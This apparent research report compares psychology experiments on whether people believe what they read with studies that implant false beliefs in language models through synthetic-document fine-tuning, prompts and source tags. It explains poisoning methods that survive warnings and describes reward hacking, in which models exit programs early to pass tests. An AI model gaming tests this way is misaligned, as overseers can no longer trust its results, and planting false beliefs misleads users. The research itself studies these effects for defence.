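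In the third experiment, which involved no interruptions, thirty students learned 20 facts about an imaginary animal, the glark, and then judged whether statements about it were true. They had speed-read some of these statements about ten seconds earlier, after being told to read without judging. Speed-reading raised accuracy on true statements from 91.6% to 95.9% and lowered it on false statements from 83.1% to 75.5%. So a student who had learned that glarks have white fur was somewhat more likely to agree that they have brown fur if she had just read that they do.

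Students were more likely to reject a false statement the second time they saw it if they had judged it the first time instead of speed-reading it. Gilbert and colleagues conclude that reading a statement is enough to leave a record of it as true. Familiarity might also explain the result. People tend to treat familiar statements as true, and a statement they have just read feels familiar, whereas people who have already judged it can remember their answer. The students still rejected three quarters of the false statements they had speed-read, so the effect of reading was limited.

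### Prison sentences

Because a wrong answer in a memory test might have no further consequences, Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993), in *You Can't Not Believe Everything You Read*, tested whether people use false information when they make a decision. Marsh and Yang (2017) report that participants read reports of robberies and played the part of the judge. The remaining details come from *Do We Believe Everything We're Told?*, an online essay about these experiments. The colour of the text showed which statements were false. The false statements made the crime seem worse in some reports and more excusable in others. Some participants also had to watch a stream of digits for the number 5 while they read. Everyone then recommended a prison term of up to 20 years. The essay gives the average recommended terms.

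| Reader | False statements made the crime worse | False statements excused it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distracted | 11.15 years | 5.83 years | 5.32 years |
| Undistracted | 7.03 years | 6.03 years | 1.00 year |

Readers who disregarded every false statement would have given about the same prison sentence whether or not those statements were incriminating, if the reports were otherwise alike. Undistracted readers came fairly close to this. Distracted readers gave sentences nearly twice as long when the false statements were incriminating, even though the reports had marked those statements as false.

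Distraction added 4.12 years to the recommended sentence when the false statements were incriminating, but took off only 0.20 years when they were excuses. Perhaps distraction also made people harsher in general, which would have hidden most of the effect of the excuses. Distracted readers did recommend about two years more on average.

In a third experiment, participants read false information about a college student and then decided how much they liked the student. Time pressure affected these judgments in much the same way that distraction had affected the sentences.

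These results are harder to dismiss than the memory tests because the false statements changed what people decided, but they do not show when the readers went wrong. The readers may have believed each statement and then failed to undo the belief, as Spinoza's account holds. Or they may have been too busy with the digits to notice the colour marking a statement as false, and so treated it like any other line in a crime report.

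### What an undecided person says

Street and Richardson (2015), in *Descartes Versus Spinoza*, object that many studies of truth bias allow people to answer only "true" or "false". Undecided participants have to pick one, so researchers cannot tell a guess from a belief.

In *Aligning Spinoza with Descartes*, Street and Kingstone (2016) develop this into a rival explanation, the "informed Cartesian" account. On their view, a distracted person is undecided about the claim and hasn't accepted it. If forced to answer, she relies on whatever general information she has. Since most of what people say is true, she will usually answer "true". The account also implies that she should lean towards "false" when she has reason to expect falsehoods.

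Their explanation fits the smiling faces very well, because the women had two answers to choose from and could base their guesses on a smile. It is less convincing for the Hopi words, because the students could answer "no information" and some did. However, the instructions reserved that answer for sentences that had appeared without a label, so it didn't quite fit when a student had seen a label but not taken it in. The explanation is weakest for the prison sentences, because nobody asked the readers whether each statement was true. Even so, an undecided juror might give an accusation some weight, and real jurors presumably do.

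### Claims that people can check

A second objection is that the false statements gave participants little to remember. If "A twyrin is a doctor" is false, a twyrin could still be almost anything else, so all a participant can record is that the sentence should be ignored. By contrast, a person who learns that "The shop is open" is false can remember that the shop is closed.

Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005), in *Believe It or Not*, tested whether believing a statement by default depends on how informative the statement is when false. They interrupted people who were taking in whether each statement was true. Interruption made people worse at remembering that statements were false, but only for statements whose falsity told them little. If people had to record every statement as true before rejecting it, interruption should have impaired their memory for both kinds.

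Gilbert and colleagues chose invented words and animals so that participants would have to rely on the labels. Richter, Schroeder and Woehrmann point out that most of the evidence for the Spinozan model comes from made-up facts like these. People normally know something about the subject of a claim. A parent who already knows about infant botulism might reject the hoax as fast as she can read it, and an experiment about twyrins could not show this.

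In a preregistered study, *Plausibility matters*, Vorms, Harris and colleagues (2022) repeated the Hopi experiment with statements that people could find more or less plausible. Under the Spinozan model, plausibility should not affect initial belief, because people assess it only afterwards. But the bias towards truth did not hold for implausible statements, which people seemed to record as false from the start. In an earlier conference report, *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*, Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019) found that people mistook false statements for true more often than the reverse when the statements were plausible, but less often when they were implausible.

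A defender of Spinoza might reply that the participants did accept the implausible statements but rejected them before the label appeared. In Gilbert and colleagues' original design, they would have had at least ten seconds to do so. Vorms and colleagues say they can rule out the explanations that would save Gilbert's account. Even if they are wrong and people can reject implausible claims before the label appears, the Hopi experiment cannot detect that people first accepted those claims.

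*Knowledge and Distrust May Go a Long Way in the Battle With Disinformation*, a review of research on spontaneous disbelief, argues that people also reject information spontaneously, without the effortful second step that the Spinozan model requires.

### The case for automatic belief

Some philosophers still defend the strong version of Spinoza's view. Mandelbaum argues in *Thinking is Believing* that people cannot consider a proposition without believing it. If he is right, people who think they are considering an idea while reserving judgement are mistaken.

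Gilbert and colleagues offered a general reason to expect people to believe what they are told by default. People believe what they see without first deciding whether to. A driver who sees what looks like oil on a desert road brakes first and works out afterwards that it was a mirage. An animal that checked every perception before acting on it would not survive long. If the ability to understand speech evolved from the ability to perceive things, people may accept the statement "There's a charging rhinoceros!" in the same way as they accept the sight of one.

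They also drew on findings from other fields. People usually take longer to judge that a simple sentence is false than that it is true, which makes sense if rejecting a claim takes an extra step. Distraction often makes people easier to persuade. People testing a hypothesis tend to look for evidence that would confirm it, as they might if merely thinking about it had made them half believe it. Each of these findings has other explanations, but the Spinozan model can explain all three.

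Porot and Mandelbaum, in *Belief*, also cite the *illusory truth effect*, in which people rate a statement as more likely to be true after encountering it repeatedly. The effect occurs with fake news, conspiracy theories, and statements that people know to be false, including "The Earth is a perfect square". Porot and Mandelbaum think the simplest explanation is that exposure to a claim causes belief in it. This conclusion seems hasty, because a rating can rise and still be very low. Someone who moves from "certainly false" to "almost certainly false" still doesn't believe that the Earth is square.

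On their account, the mind accepts claims by default and without effort, but doesn't necessarily keep believing them. A separate system can reject a claim after checking its plausibility, its source and its fit with what the person already believes. Checking takes attention, so it fails when someone is distracted. People also check selectively, mostly when they expect an attack on beliefs they care about. A religious person at dinner with two famous atheists would examine their remarks with care, but if one of them misstated the population of Norway, she would probably let it pass.

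Porot and Mandelbaum also describe two ways people revise beliefs. People readily give up the belief that the Amazon is the longest river when they see evidence for the Nile, but they tend to reject evidence that threatens a belief that is part of how they see themselves. Porot and Mandelbaum cite a study of 86 countries as a possible large-scale sign of this. In that study, partisanship was about six percentage points higher just before elections than in quiet periods, although voters have the most information then. Campaigns are designed to rouse supporters, so the figure is weak evidence for any particular mechanism, and Porot and Mandelbaum grant that more than one factor is probably involved.

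This version of the theory is consistent with much of the evidence against the original. Porot and Mandelbaum accept, for instance, that people in a sceptical frame of mind seem able to reject information quickly. This concession fits the results on implausible statements better than Gilbert and colleagues' claim that warnings make no difference. But it also makes the theory harder to test, because any quick rejection might have followed an even quicker acceptance.

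The answer depends in part on what one means by belief. Porot and Mandelbaum identify beliefs by what they do, such as serving as premises in further reasoning and guiding action. The distracted readers of the robbery reports both reasoned from the false statements and acted on them. If a state lasts a fifth of a second and affects neither reasoning nor action, it is hard to see why it should count as a belief on this definition.

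### Epistemic vigilance

The interruption experiments concern the first moments after someone understands a claim. Some theories of communication address how people avoid being misled by one another over the longer run.

Sperber and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, argue that people have evolved ways of checking what others say. Listeners judge whether the speaker is competent and honest, and how well the claim fits with what they already believe. Sperber and colleagues argue that communication could not have lasted without such checks. If listeners believed everything, speakers would gain by lying to them. Listeners would then do better to ignore what they heard, and speakers would have no reason to go on talking.

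Hugo Mercier, one of the authors, developed the argument in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). He prefers the term *open vigilance*, because the same checks that protect people from bad information also let them accept surprising claims from a source that has earned their trust. He examines the cases usually cited as proof of gullibility, including propaganda, brainwashing, advertising, fake news and rumours, and finds the evidence weak in each. He expects people to become more stubborn when their more sophisticated checks break down, since refusing to change one's mind is the safer reaction. The Spinozan model, by contrast, predicts they will become easier to convince.

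Porot and Mandelbaum accept that people make such checks and object only to treating them as a complete explanation. They note that the theory of vigilance might seem to have no bearing on whether Descartes or Spinoza was right. A person could accept every claim for a moment and still reject most false ones within a minute, which would make her credulous by the definition above but not gullible. Mercier's evidence that propaganda often fails therefore doesn't refute Spinoza, and an experiment in which a tone distracts students from nonsense words doesn't show that propaganda could make them believe anything.

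The theory of vigilance explains why people trust some speakers more than others, which the Spinozan model leaves largely open. A parent may ignore a stranger's advice about honey but follow the same advice from her doctor. However, the theory doesn't obviously predict the illusory truth effect. Hearing the same unsupported claim five times from one source provides no more evidence than hearing it once, so a well-designed system of checks ought to ignore the repetition.

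### Truth-default theory

Timothy Levine, who studies deception, takes a position between these views. According to his *truth-default theory*, which he set out in 2014, people ordinarily presume that others are being honest. They do not consider the possibility of a lie and dismiss it. It simply doesn't occur to them until something arouses suspicion, such as an obvious motive for lying, a clash with known facts, or a warning from someone else. Levine argues that this works well because most people are honest most of the time, and a small number of prolific liars tell a large share of the lies. (Whether that is enough to justify the default is a separate matter.)

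The theory helps to explain why people do so badly when psychologists ask them to spot lies. Their accuracy depends on how common lies are:

accuracy = (share of honest statements × share of those believed) + (share of lies × share of those disbelieved)

Someone who believes 75% of honest statements and disbelieves 35% of lies would be right 55% of the time in a laboratory test where half the statements are lies, which is barely better than chance. If only 5% of the statements she hears in ordinary life are lies, she would be right 73% of the time there. Such a test therefore makes a truth bias look much more harmful than it usually is.

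Levine holds that people presume a speaker is honest, which is different from Spinoza's view that they presume the statement is true. A reader may think the parent in the forum is sincere but wrong about honey. She has then kept to the truth default without accepting the claim, although on the strong Spinozan view she must accept it before she can reject it. Truth-default theory also does not cover how memory records a statement, so the results on interruption provide little evidence for or against it.

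Levine's truth-default theory differs from the theory of vigilance over what happens when nothing seems wrong. Under Levine's theory, a reader of the honey hoax who has no reason for suspicion will never wonder whether the institute it cites is real. Sperber and colleagues hold that she is already checking at some low level, so she may at least notice that she has never heard of the institute and hold the belief less firmly. To distinguish the two theories, an experiment would have to test how people respond to a suspicious detail without asking them to look for lies, because asking would make them suspicious.

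## Do language models believe what they are trained on?

The dispute between Descartes and Spinoza assumes that people have beliefs, but it is less obvious that language models do. A model trained on the honey hoax will give a high probability to the hoax's next sentence. A sceptic can say that training only ever produces probabilities about what people write, and that these aren't beliefs about honey.

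### Belief as a pattern of behaviour

Assigning a high probability to a word is not the same as believing something. A model can predict "Watson" after "Elementary, my dear" without believing that Sherlock Holmes existed. *Are language models rational?* (2024) makes a related point about minds in general, which is that a belief is mistaken if it is false, but there is nothing wrong with imagining something false. So even if a model's internal states represent the world, they may not be beliefs.

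One reply is to look at what the model does. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses the view that believing something is being disposed to behave in certain ways. In the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's version, someone who believes a claim tends to act in ways that would satisfy her desires if that claim and her other beliefs were true. For example, a parent who wants a healthy baby and believes the hoax will buy honey. It is unclear whether a model has desires, but users give it tasks, and we can check whether it does them in ways that would work if the claim were true. In this report, we therefore say that a model believes a claim only if it asserts the claim, uses it in related tasks and defends it.

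Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether attributing beliefs to models helps to predict their behaviour. They used 500 cases from each of three settings: patients who might need a test for kidney disease, games in which players try to work out who is secretly the werewolf, and social science experiments with results to forecast. They asked each model 16 questions about every case. Some asked for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to test the patient or accept a bet. They then inferred one number, z, from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For a yes-or-no decision, their formula is

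log(P(yes) / P(no)) = a + b × log(z / (1 − z))

Here z is the degree of belief, and a and b are constants for each question. For example, if a is 1.4 and b is 2, a model with z = 0.33 recommends the test about half the time, and one with z = 0.5 recommends it about 80% of the time. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly roughly 80 to 95% of the time. They were much less accurate for weaker models.

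"Belief" may be a useful word for whatever makes a capable model's answers consistent, but a model that consistently pretended to believe something would also give consistent answers. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, think it plausible that models have degrees of confidence, but warn that the usual methods may not measure them accurately. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes criteria that an internal representation must meet to count as a belief, and accepts that models may have no representations that meet them. A good test therefore needs situations in which believing and pretending lead to different answers, and preferably some evidence from inside the model.

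### Training a model on a false claim

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not* (unrelated to the 2005 paper of that name), ran tests of this kind on 24 false claims. They mainly used *synthetic document fine-tuning*, which trains a model on many machine-written documents that treat a claim as true.

One of the claims Slocum and colleagues used was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They began with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim was true. A language model then wrote and revised news articles, textbook passages, academic papers and other documents set in that world, averaging about 500 tokens each. The researchers mixed 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture, usually with one claim per model. The web pages helped stop the model from bringing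 up cakes unprompted.

They compared this method with two others. One put the claim in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation, using the most effective of 20 prompts that another model wrote. The other directly edited the parameters that store a particular fact.

To test whether a model used the claim, the researchers gave it tasks that a hotter oven would affect, such as writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They also challenged the claim by telling the model that it had been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense, asking it to find the mistakes in a passage that supported the claim, or having a second model argue against the claim for four turns.

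Direct editing mostly failed. Prompted models did well on the tasks but often gave up the claim when challenged. Fine-tuned models used most claims in their work and kept defending them, sometimes trying to persuade the other model that it was wrong. The results depended on how plausible the claim was.

| Grade of claim | Example | When challenged | Strict test of internal representations |
|---|---|---|---|
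| Event after the model's training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Belief usually survived | Failed to detect any of the false claims |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Belief usually survived | Failed to detect 3 of 5 |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Belief usually survived | Detected the false claims |
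| Egregious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Belief was fragile | Detected the false claims |

The result for the first grade is the least impressive, because the original model already rated many of these claims as likely. Slocum and colleagues chose surprising real events, so the false versions, in which nothing surprising happened, sounded more probable. The scores for open questions also exclude refusals, and on this grade the fine-tuned model refused about 20% of the time and the original model about 50%.

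The gravity claim is a good example of partial belief. The fine-tuned model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, and the claim even affected its estimates of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars. But when asked to criticise a passage stating the law, the model could identify the law as false.

Slocum and colleagues also tested whether reasoning for longer would weaken a model's belief. They trained Qwen3-32B, which is designed to reason before answering, on six of the claims and had it look for contradictions for up to about 1,200 tokens. This made almost no difference. The model changed its position while reasoning in 10% of cases or fewer. When it did, it usually moved towards the truth on egregious claims but towards the falsehood on more plausible ones. Across several families of models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, belief in the false claims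 stayed level or rose with size.

### Evidence from inside the model

The researchers also trained *probes*, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations to tell true statements from false ones. After fine-tuning, a probe trained on general knowledge usually classified the implanted claim as true and the fact it replaced as false, except for the most egregious claims. Prompting also caused this probe to misclassify claims, even though the prompted models often abandoned them under pressure, so passing the probe's test is weak evidence of belief.

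A stricter probe was trained on examples of implanted claims. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller model with 8 billion parameters, and added 20 subjects on which they hadn't trained it. They trained the probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the one they had left out. The last column of the table covers this test. Only false claims about events went undetected.

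Detection doesn't prove that the model disbelieved a claim. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise much more often than web pages do, and the probe may have picked up traces of that style.

### Documents that announce their own falsehood

The experiment most relevant to credulity is in an appendix to the study. Slocum and colleagues put a warning at the top of every synthetic document, saying that somebody had inserted the document into the training data to make models believe something false. A second version of the warning also summarized the claims and identified which parts were false.

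The warnings weakened belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on the others. But when the researchers asked the model directly whether the documents were trustworthy, it easily found the warning and judged the documents false. Either it did not use this ability during training, or using it did not prevent the claim from becoming a belief.

The loss may help explain this. A model lowers its loss by predicting the rest of the document, whether or not the document starts with a warning. In principle it could learn a simple form of vigilance, predicting 450°F in documents with such warnings and 350°F in others. But the other half of the fine-tuning data consisted of ordinary web pages, and probably few of them mentioned the temperature for baking cakes. Little in the data therefore penalised the model for learning the claim outright and repeating it when no warning was present.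 This is only a possible explanation, since the experiment did not vary how often the other pages gave the correct temperature.

More obvious warnings worked no better. One version described each text as a fake document from "Makebelievistan", and again only belief in egregious claims fell. It made no difference whether the documents cited real institutions, invented ones or none, although models can learn to trust some sources more than others under different conditions. It mattered more that the documents stated the claim directly and agreed with one another. The invented institute in the honey hoax may therefore do less to persuade a model than to persuade a parent.

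Slocum and colleagues also trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post about synthetic document fine-tuning before using the technique on that model. The earlier training did not make the model resistant to the technique.

### Why an instruction to pretend worked differently

Replacing the training documents with conversations between a user and an assistant did prevent belief. Each conversation started with a system prompt that listed the claims as false and told the model to pretend they were true. When the researchers removed the prompt after training and questioned the model normally, it did not believe any grade of claim.

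This version changed both the format and the instruction, but other experiments in the appendix help to separate their effects.

| Text added in training | Documents | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Warning that the content is false | Weakened belief in egregious claims only | Weakened belief in egregious claims only |
| Instruction to pretend that it is true | Prevented belief in egregious claims and weakened others on one test | Prevented belief in all grades of claim |

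Changing the format alone made little difference, and the instruction worked fully only in conversations. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the model play a role, so training changes its behavior in that role but not its ordinary answers. A document may not prompt role-play in the same way, because chat models learn to follow instructions mostly in conversations.

*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) gives a related explanation of why asking for an unwanted trait during training can stop a model from adopting it generally. The request makes the model show the trait straight away, so training has less to change. If a model gives probability p to the next token, the loss pushes up that token's score (the number that the model converts into a probability) by an amount proportional to 1 − p. If p for "450" is 0.02 without the instruction and 0.9 with it, the instruction reduces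 the push to about a tenth, because 1 − p falls from 0.98 to 0.1.

This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. The longer warning also summarised the false claims, which should have made them easier to predict, yet it prevented very little. An instruction to pretend may raise their probability much more than a summary does, or giving the model a role may itself matter.

A separate test suggests that the successfully fine-tuned models were not just pretending. Slocum and colleagues told a model to pretend that a claim was true, without fine-tuning it. It did well on direct questions but poorly when they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning. Models fine-tuned on the documents usually did well in both cases.

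### False claims in the prompt

A person usually encounters a claim once and then decides whether to believe it. Putting a claim in a model's prompt is closer to this than training the model on 40,000 documents. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to build a model that would believe any claim placed in a marked part of its system prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about many false claims, with the relevant claim in the marked part before each document, and then tested the model on new claims.

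An answer counted as showing belief only if it acted on the claim without naming the prompt as the source. On simple questions, the original model gave such answers 9% of the time. The figure rose to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000. When the original model acted on a claim, it nearly always named the source.

In a harder test, the researchers asked each model about a false claim and whether it was accurate, then told the model twice that reliable sources disagreed. They held four conversations about each of 80 claims. The original model maintained the claim in 0.6% of conversations, or about 2 of 320. The fine-tuned model maintained it in 47%, and in 55% after further training that rewarded it for using claims without citing the prompt.

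The gap is large, but it does not show how often each model abandoned the claim when challenged, because a conversation counted only if the model endorsed the claim at the start and still did after both rebuttals. The original model's 0.6% therefore partly reflects conversations in which it rejected the claim straight away, as the first question invited it to do. Fine-tuning on a single claim held up better under rebuttal than either version of the new method.

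The extra training could also have taught the model to hide the source of a claim without making it believe the claim more firmly. Sutradhar and Roger used a method that translates a model's internal activations into words, and counted how many of the top ten were words such as "false" and "wrong". Just after a false claim in the prompt, the original model averaged 0.53 such words, compared with 0.01 after a true one. The fine-tuned model averaged about 0.01 for both. This is consistent with the fine-tuned model treating false claims as true, but the count did not predict which claims it would maintain when challenged. The correlation was 0.03, and it reached only −0.37 in the model with the extra training.

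Model size made a difference. After similar fine-tuning, a model with 27 billion parameters acted on about 90% of the claims, but in at most 20% of cases without citing the prompt. It mostly treated the claim as something it had been told.

Sutradhar and Roger also asked models whether various things were real or fictional, including minerals, rivers and companies that the researchers had just invented. The original model gave the invented things a 0.8% probability of being real. Models fine-tuned on documents about a single false claim gave them 34% on average, and the model trained on many claims gave them 12%. All the models remained confident that real things were real. Training on enough confident falsehoods about one subject may therefore make a model more credulous about others.

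### A belief that did not affect later learning

A model can pass tests of belief and still learn from later training as if its beliefs had not changed. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) studied *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score by cheating, for example by making a program exit before the tests can run. Models that learn to cheat this way can start to behave badly in other settings, but telling them during training that cheating is acceptable largely prevents this.

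Jose and Stastny tried to teach the same thing in advance. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws in tests. The model spoke well of reward hacking, defended this view when challenged, and approved of its own cheating. The researchers then trained it on programming problems that rewarded cheating. The belief seemed to increase misbehaviour, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had learned to cheat without the documents.

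Documents could affect later learning when they introduced a new connection. After training on about 19,000 documents that described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their results, a model that learned to cheat also gave more answers to moral questions that judged actions by their results. Jose and Stastny think the first attempt failed because it had to override a connection between cheating and bad behaviour that the model had learned in pretraining. They tested only one model and one set of training problems, and a claim that cheating is acceptable is partly a value judgement. Still, their result shows that the usual tests can miss part of what we expect a belief to do.

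### Models and Gilbert's subjects

The experiments on models, like those of Gilbert and colleagues, used claims labelled as false. Training on documents with warnings looks most like the trials in which a tone interrupted the students, since the label was present but had little effect. However, the students saw one short sentence with each label, while the warning to the model came before hundreds of words supporting the claim.

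The comparison between people and models is weaker for mental effort. In the robbery experiment, false statements swayed distracted readers far more than undistracted ones. In ordinary training, a model does not reason about a document before the program adjusts its parameters. The extra thinking in Slocum and colleagues' experiments came much later, when the model answered questions. Researchers could test the effect of effort properly by having a model assess each document first and including the assessment in the training text.

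Like the people Vorms and colleagues tested, models were more likely to reject implausible claims, and they were also more likely to heed warnings about such claims. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, on most measures, the probability that the original model gave to the false answer explained nearly 60% of the variation in how well fine-tuning worked. This similarity between people and models doesn't favour Spinoza's account, because anyone who weighs new claims against existing knowledge would also need more persuading that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

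Telling the fine-tuned models afterwards that they had learned something false lowered their belief only slightly. Gilbert's students received their corrections within seconds, and even those with time to take them in sometimes remembered false sentences as true. A correction in a prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, so it doesn't last the way a person's memory of a correction can. Further training on accurate documents would be closer to correcting a person.

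The biggest difference is the amount of text. The 40,000 documents contain about 20 million tokens, or roughly 15 million words, which would take a person 1,000 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Belief usually appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 50 to 250 hours of reading. Someone who spent six working weeks reading articles about baking cakes at 450°F would probably believe them too, and few people would call her credulous. But if every article had begun by saying it was false, she would probably have distrusted the articles and kept her earlier views about baking.

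Language models don't seem to follow Spinoza's account, in which understanding a claim once is enough to believe it. A single document changes a model's parameters only slightly, and belief builds up over thousands of documents. Like a credulous person, though, a model comes to believe a plausible claim at much the same rate whether or not the documents come with a warning.

In pretraining, the honey hoax would also be one page among many, some of which would contradict it, whereas the false documents in the fine-tuning experiments all agreed and came last in training. A page that debunks the hoax argues against giving honey to babies throughout, while Slocum and colleagues' documents argued for the false claim after a brief warning. Their results give developers no reason to remove fact-checks from the training data.

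## Labelling sources instead of removing text

A filter must either keep or drop the page containing the honey hoax before training begins. A developer could instead keep the page and label it with its source, such as the website's address. If pages with that label often contradict the rest of the training text, the model might learn to rely on them less. The parent's misspelt post could also stay, and nobody would need to judge either page in advance.

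Labelling works only if the model learns from the label that a certain website recommends honey for newborns, without coming to treat honey as safe for them. When Slocum and colleagues put warnings on false documents, the model mostly still treated plausible claims as true, but little else in the training data gave it a reason to distinguish what a document claims from what is true.

### Learning which tag to rely on

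Krasheninnikov et al. (2024) gave a model such a reason in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They took facts about 4,000 famous people and replaced most of the names with random strings as aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. They then fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, in two stages.

The training text for the first stage contained definitions, which stated whom an alias such as xyz stood for, and questions with answers, such as what xyz did (she was a queen). Every definition began with one of two tags, which, like the aliases, were random strings with no prior meaning to the model. Definitions with the helpful tag were right, so knowing that xyz was Cleopatra made the answers about xyz easier to predict. Definitions with the unhelpful tag were wrong. One might state that abc was Socrates when the answers about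 abc described somebody who had lived in Britain. Each tag covered 1,000 people. The definitions and questions were in separate documents, so the model had to connect them itself.

In the second stage, the model trained only on new definitions, covering about 320 people per tag. The researchers then asked questions about the new aliases and counted an answer as right if it fitted the definition. The model did better on aliases whose definitions carried the helpful tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe the difference as "small but significant", and it persisted over 20 runs. The gap was wider when they asked directly who an alias was, although the model answered fewer of those questions correctly.

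The second stage contained no questions, so nothing in it rewarded the model for treating the tags differently. The loss on the definitions was practically the same under both tags, so the model had learned to reproduce both kinds of definition equally well, but it used one kind more when answering questions. A developer would want the same thing to happen with the hoax.

The model used the tags even when they were not perfectly reliable. When definitions under each tag were right only half the time, it correctly ignored the tags. When the tags were 95% reliable, it relied more on a wrong definition with the helpful tag than on a right one with the unhelpful tag, even though the training questions showed which definition was right. A source's good record can evidently lead a model to believe its occasional falsehoods, which is a drawback if a respected health site publishes the hoax.

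It is hard to explain why the model did better on the direct question with definitions under a new tag than with those under the helpful one. At least on that test, it seems to have learned to discount the unhelpful tag more than to rely on the helpful one. The anomaly disappeared when the researchers merged the two stages.

### Model size, batch size and a possible mechanism

The effect first became noticeable in models with 1 billion parameters and grew with size. This may be partly because small models know too little history to tell which definitions fit the answers. A weak version of the effect appeared in a much smaller model trained from scratch on a number puzzle that required no outside knowledge.

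The effect also depended on *batch size*, the number of examples the training program averages over before each time it adjusts the parameters. The effect was weaker with larger batches and practically vanished when a batch contained nearly the whole dataset. Overall accuracy also fell as batches grew, so batch size may not have been the direct cause.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest a mechanism. Each training example pushes the parameters in some direction, its *gradient*. If g_d is the gradient of a definition and g_q is that of a question about the same person, their similarity is

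cos(g_d, g_q) = (g_d · g_q) / (|g_d| × |g_q|)

The cosine similarity between the gradient for a definition and the gradient for the right answers is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. After the first stage, it was higher for new definitions with the helpful tag, so learning one of these moved the model further towards the right answers than learning one with the unhelpful tag. The researchers don't know why the gradients align. They also used only artificial data with a handful of tags, whereas a web crawl contains millions of sites, most of which contribute few pages.

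### Why formal text has an advantage

The style of a web page already serves as a kind of label, because it gives some indication of where the page came from. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested whether models learn more readily from some styles than others. They invented 1,000 people and gave each person two conflicting sets of facts, such as two birthplaces and two universities. Five texts in one style gave the first set, and five in another style gave the second. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on all the texts, then checked which set of facts the model assigned a higher probability when the facts were stated in short, plain sentences.

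| Styles compared | Cases in which the first style's version was more probable |
|---|---|
| Newspaper against novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report against novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper against social media | 60.7% |
| Correct against poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Scientific report against social media | 59.1% |
| Newspaper against scientific report | 50.3% |

A score of 50% means no preference, so these preferences are real but moderate. They were stronger in larger models of one family. In a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, newspapers beat social media 77.3% of the time. Correct spelling won 74.5% of the time for dates of birth but only 48.1% for the subject a person had studied. Newspapers still beat novels when the test sentences were in the style of a novel, so the model was not just matching the style of the test.

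Li and colleagues propose that a model learns which features are common in texts that agree with other texts, and then favours new claims from texts with those features. To test this, they trained a model on conflicting texts about people, each starting with the name of an invented newspaper from one of two groups. For some people, they added neutral texts and varied the share that supported the first group's version. For the others, they gave only the two conflicting versions. When the neutral texts were evenly divided, the model favoured neither group's version for this second set of people. When nine in ten supported the first group, the model favoured that group's version for the second set too. This preference took about ten passes over the data to develop fully.

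The researchers could also change the preference for newspapers over novels. The preference disappeared when neutral texts supported both styles equally, and it reversed when nine in ten supported the novels. This is good evidence that agreement between texts can create such preferences during fine-tuning, but weaker evidence about how they arose in pretraining, which the researchers did not manipulate.

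A model may learn more readily from text written in the style of health journalism, because most pages in that style agree with the rest of the web. If so, it would learn more readily from a polished hoax in that style than from a parent's accurate post whose spelling resembles that of less reliable pages. A quality filter favours the same polished style, so filtering and training would both give the hoax an advantage.

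Labelling each website separately could reduce this advantage if the site has published other claims that conflict with the rest of the data. But a new site has no such record, and an owner whose site develops a bad record can start another. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also worry that widespread conspiracy theories or common misunderstandings could support one another well enough to look reliable. Coherent errors cause the same problem for a model trained without source labels.

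### Training with web addresses

Allen-Zhu and Li made an early case for labels in 2024 with synthetic biographies. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) reports that Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the biographies with unrelated text and found that a model memorised more of the biographical facts when each biography began with a special token. They argued that the token helped the model recognise a good source, much as a web address might. The biographies were useful because they contained the facts in the test, so the experiment did not examine whether a model can discount false claims.

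Gao and colleagues put the real web address of each document's site, such as en.wikipedia.org, before the document for the first 90% of pretraining, then left the addresses out for the last 10%. They calculated the loss only on the document, so the model used the address without being trained to predict it. The table compares models with 1.6 billion parameters on ten tests, including TruthfulQA, which asks questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions.

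| Training | Average of ten tests | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| 160 billion tokens, no labels | 55.7 | 35.2 |
| 160 billion tokens, stricter quality filter | 56.0 | 37.8 |
| 240 billion tokens, no labels | 56.7 | 37.8 |
| 160 billion tokens, web addresses | 56.7 | 38.5 |

The labelled model matched the average score of a model trained on 50% more text. Its loss on ordinary text was no better than the unlabelled model's, so the labels improved test scores without improving prediction in general. The labels were used in addition to filtering, because all the text came from DCLM-Baseline, which had already passed a strict filter. Gao and colleagues also present labels as something to combine with data selection. They trained each model once, so the small difference between the last two TruthfulQA scores may be due to chance.

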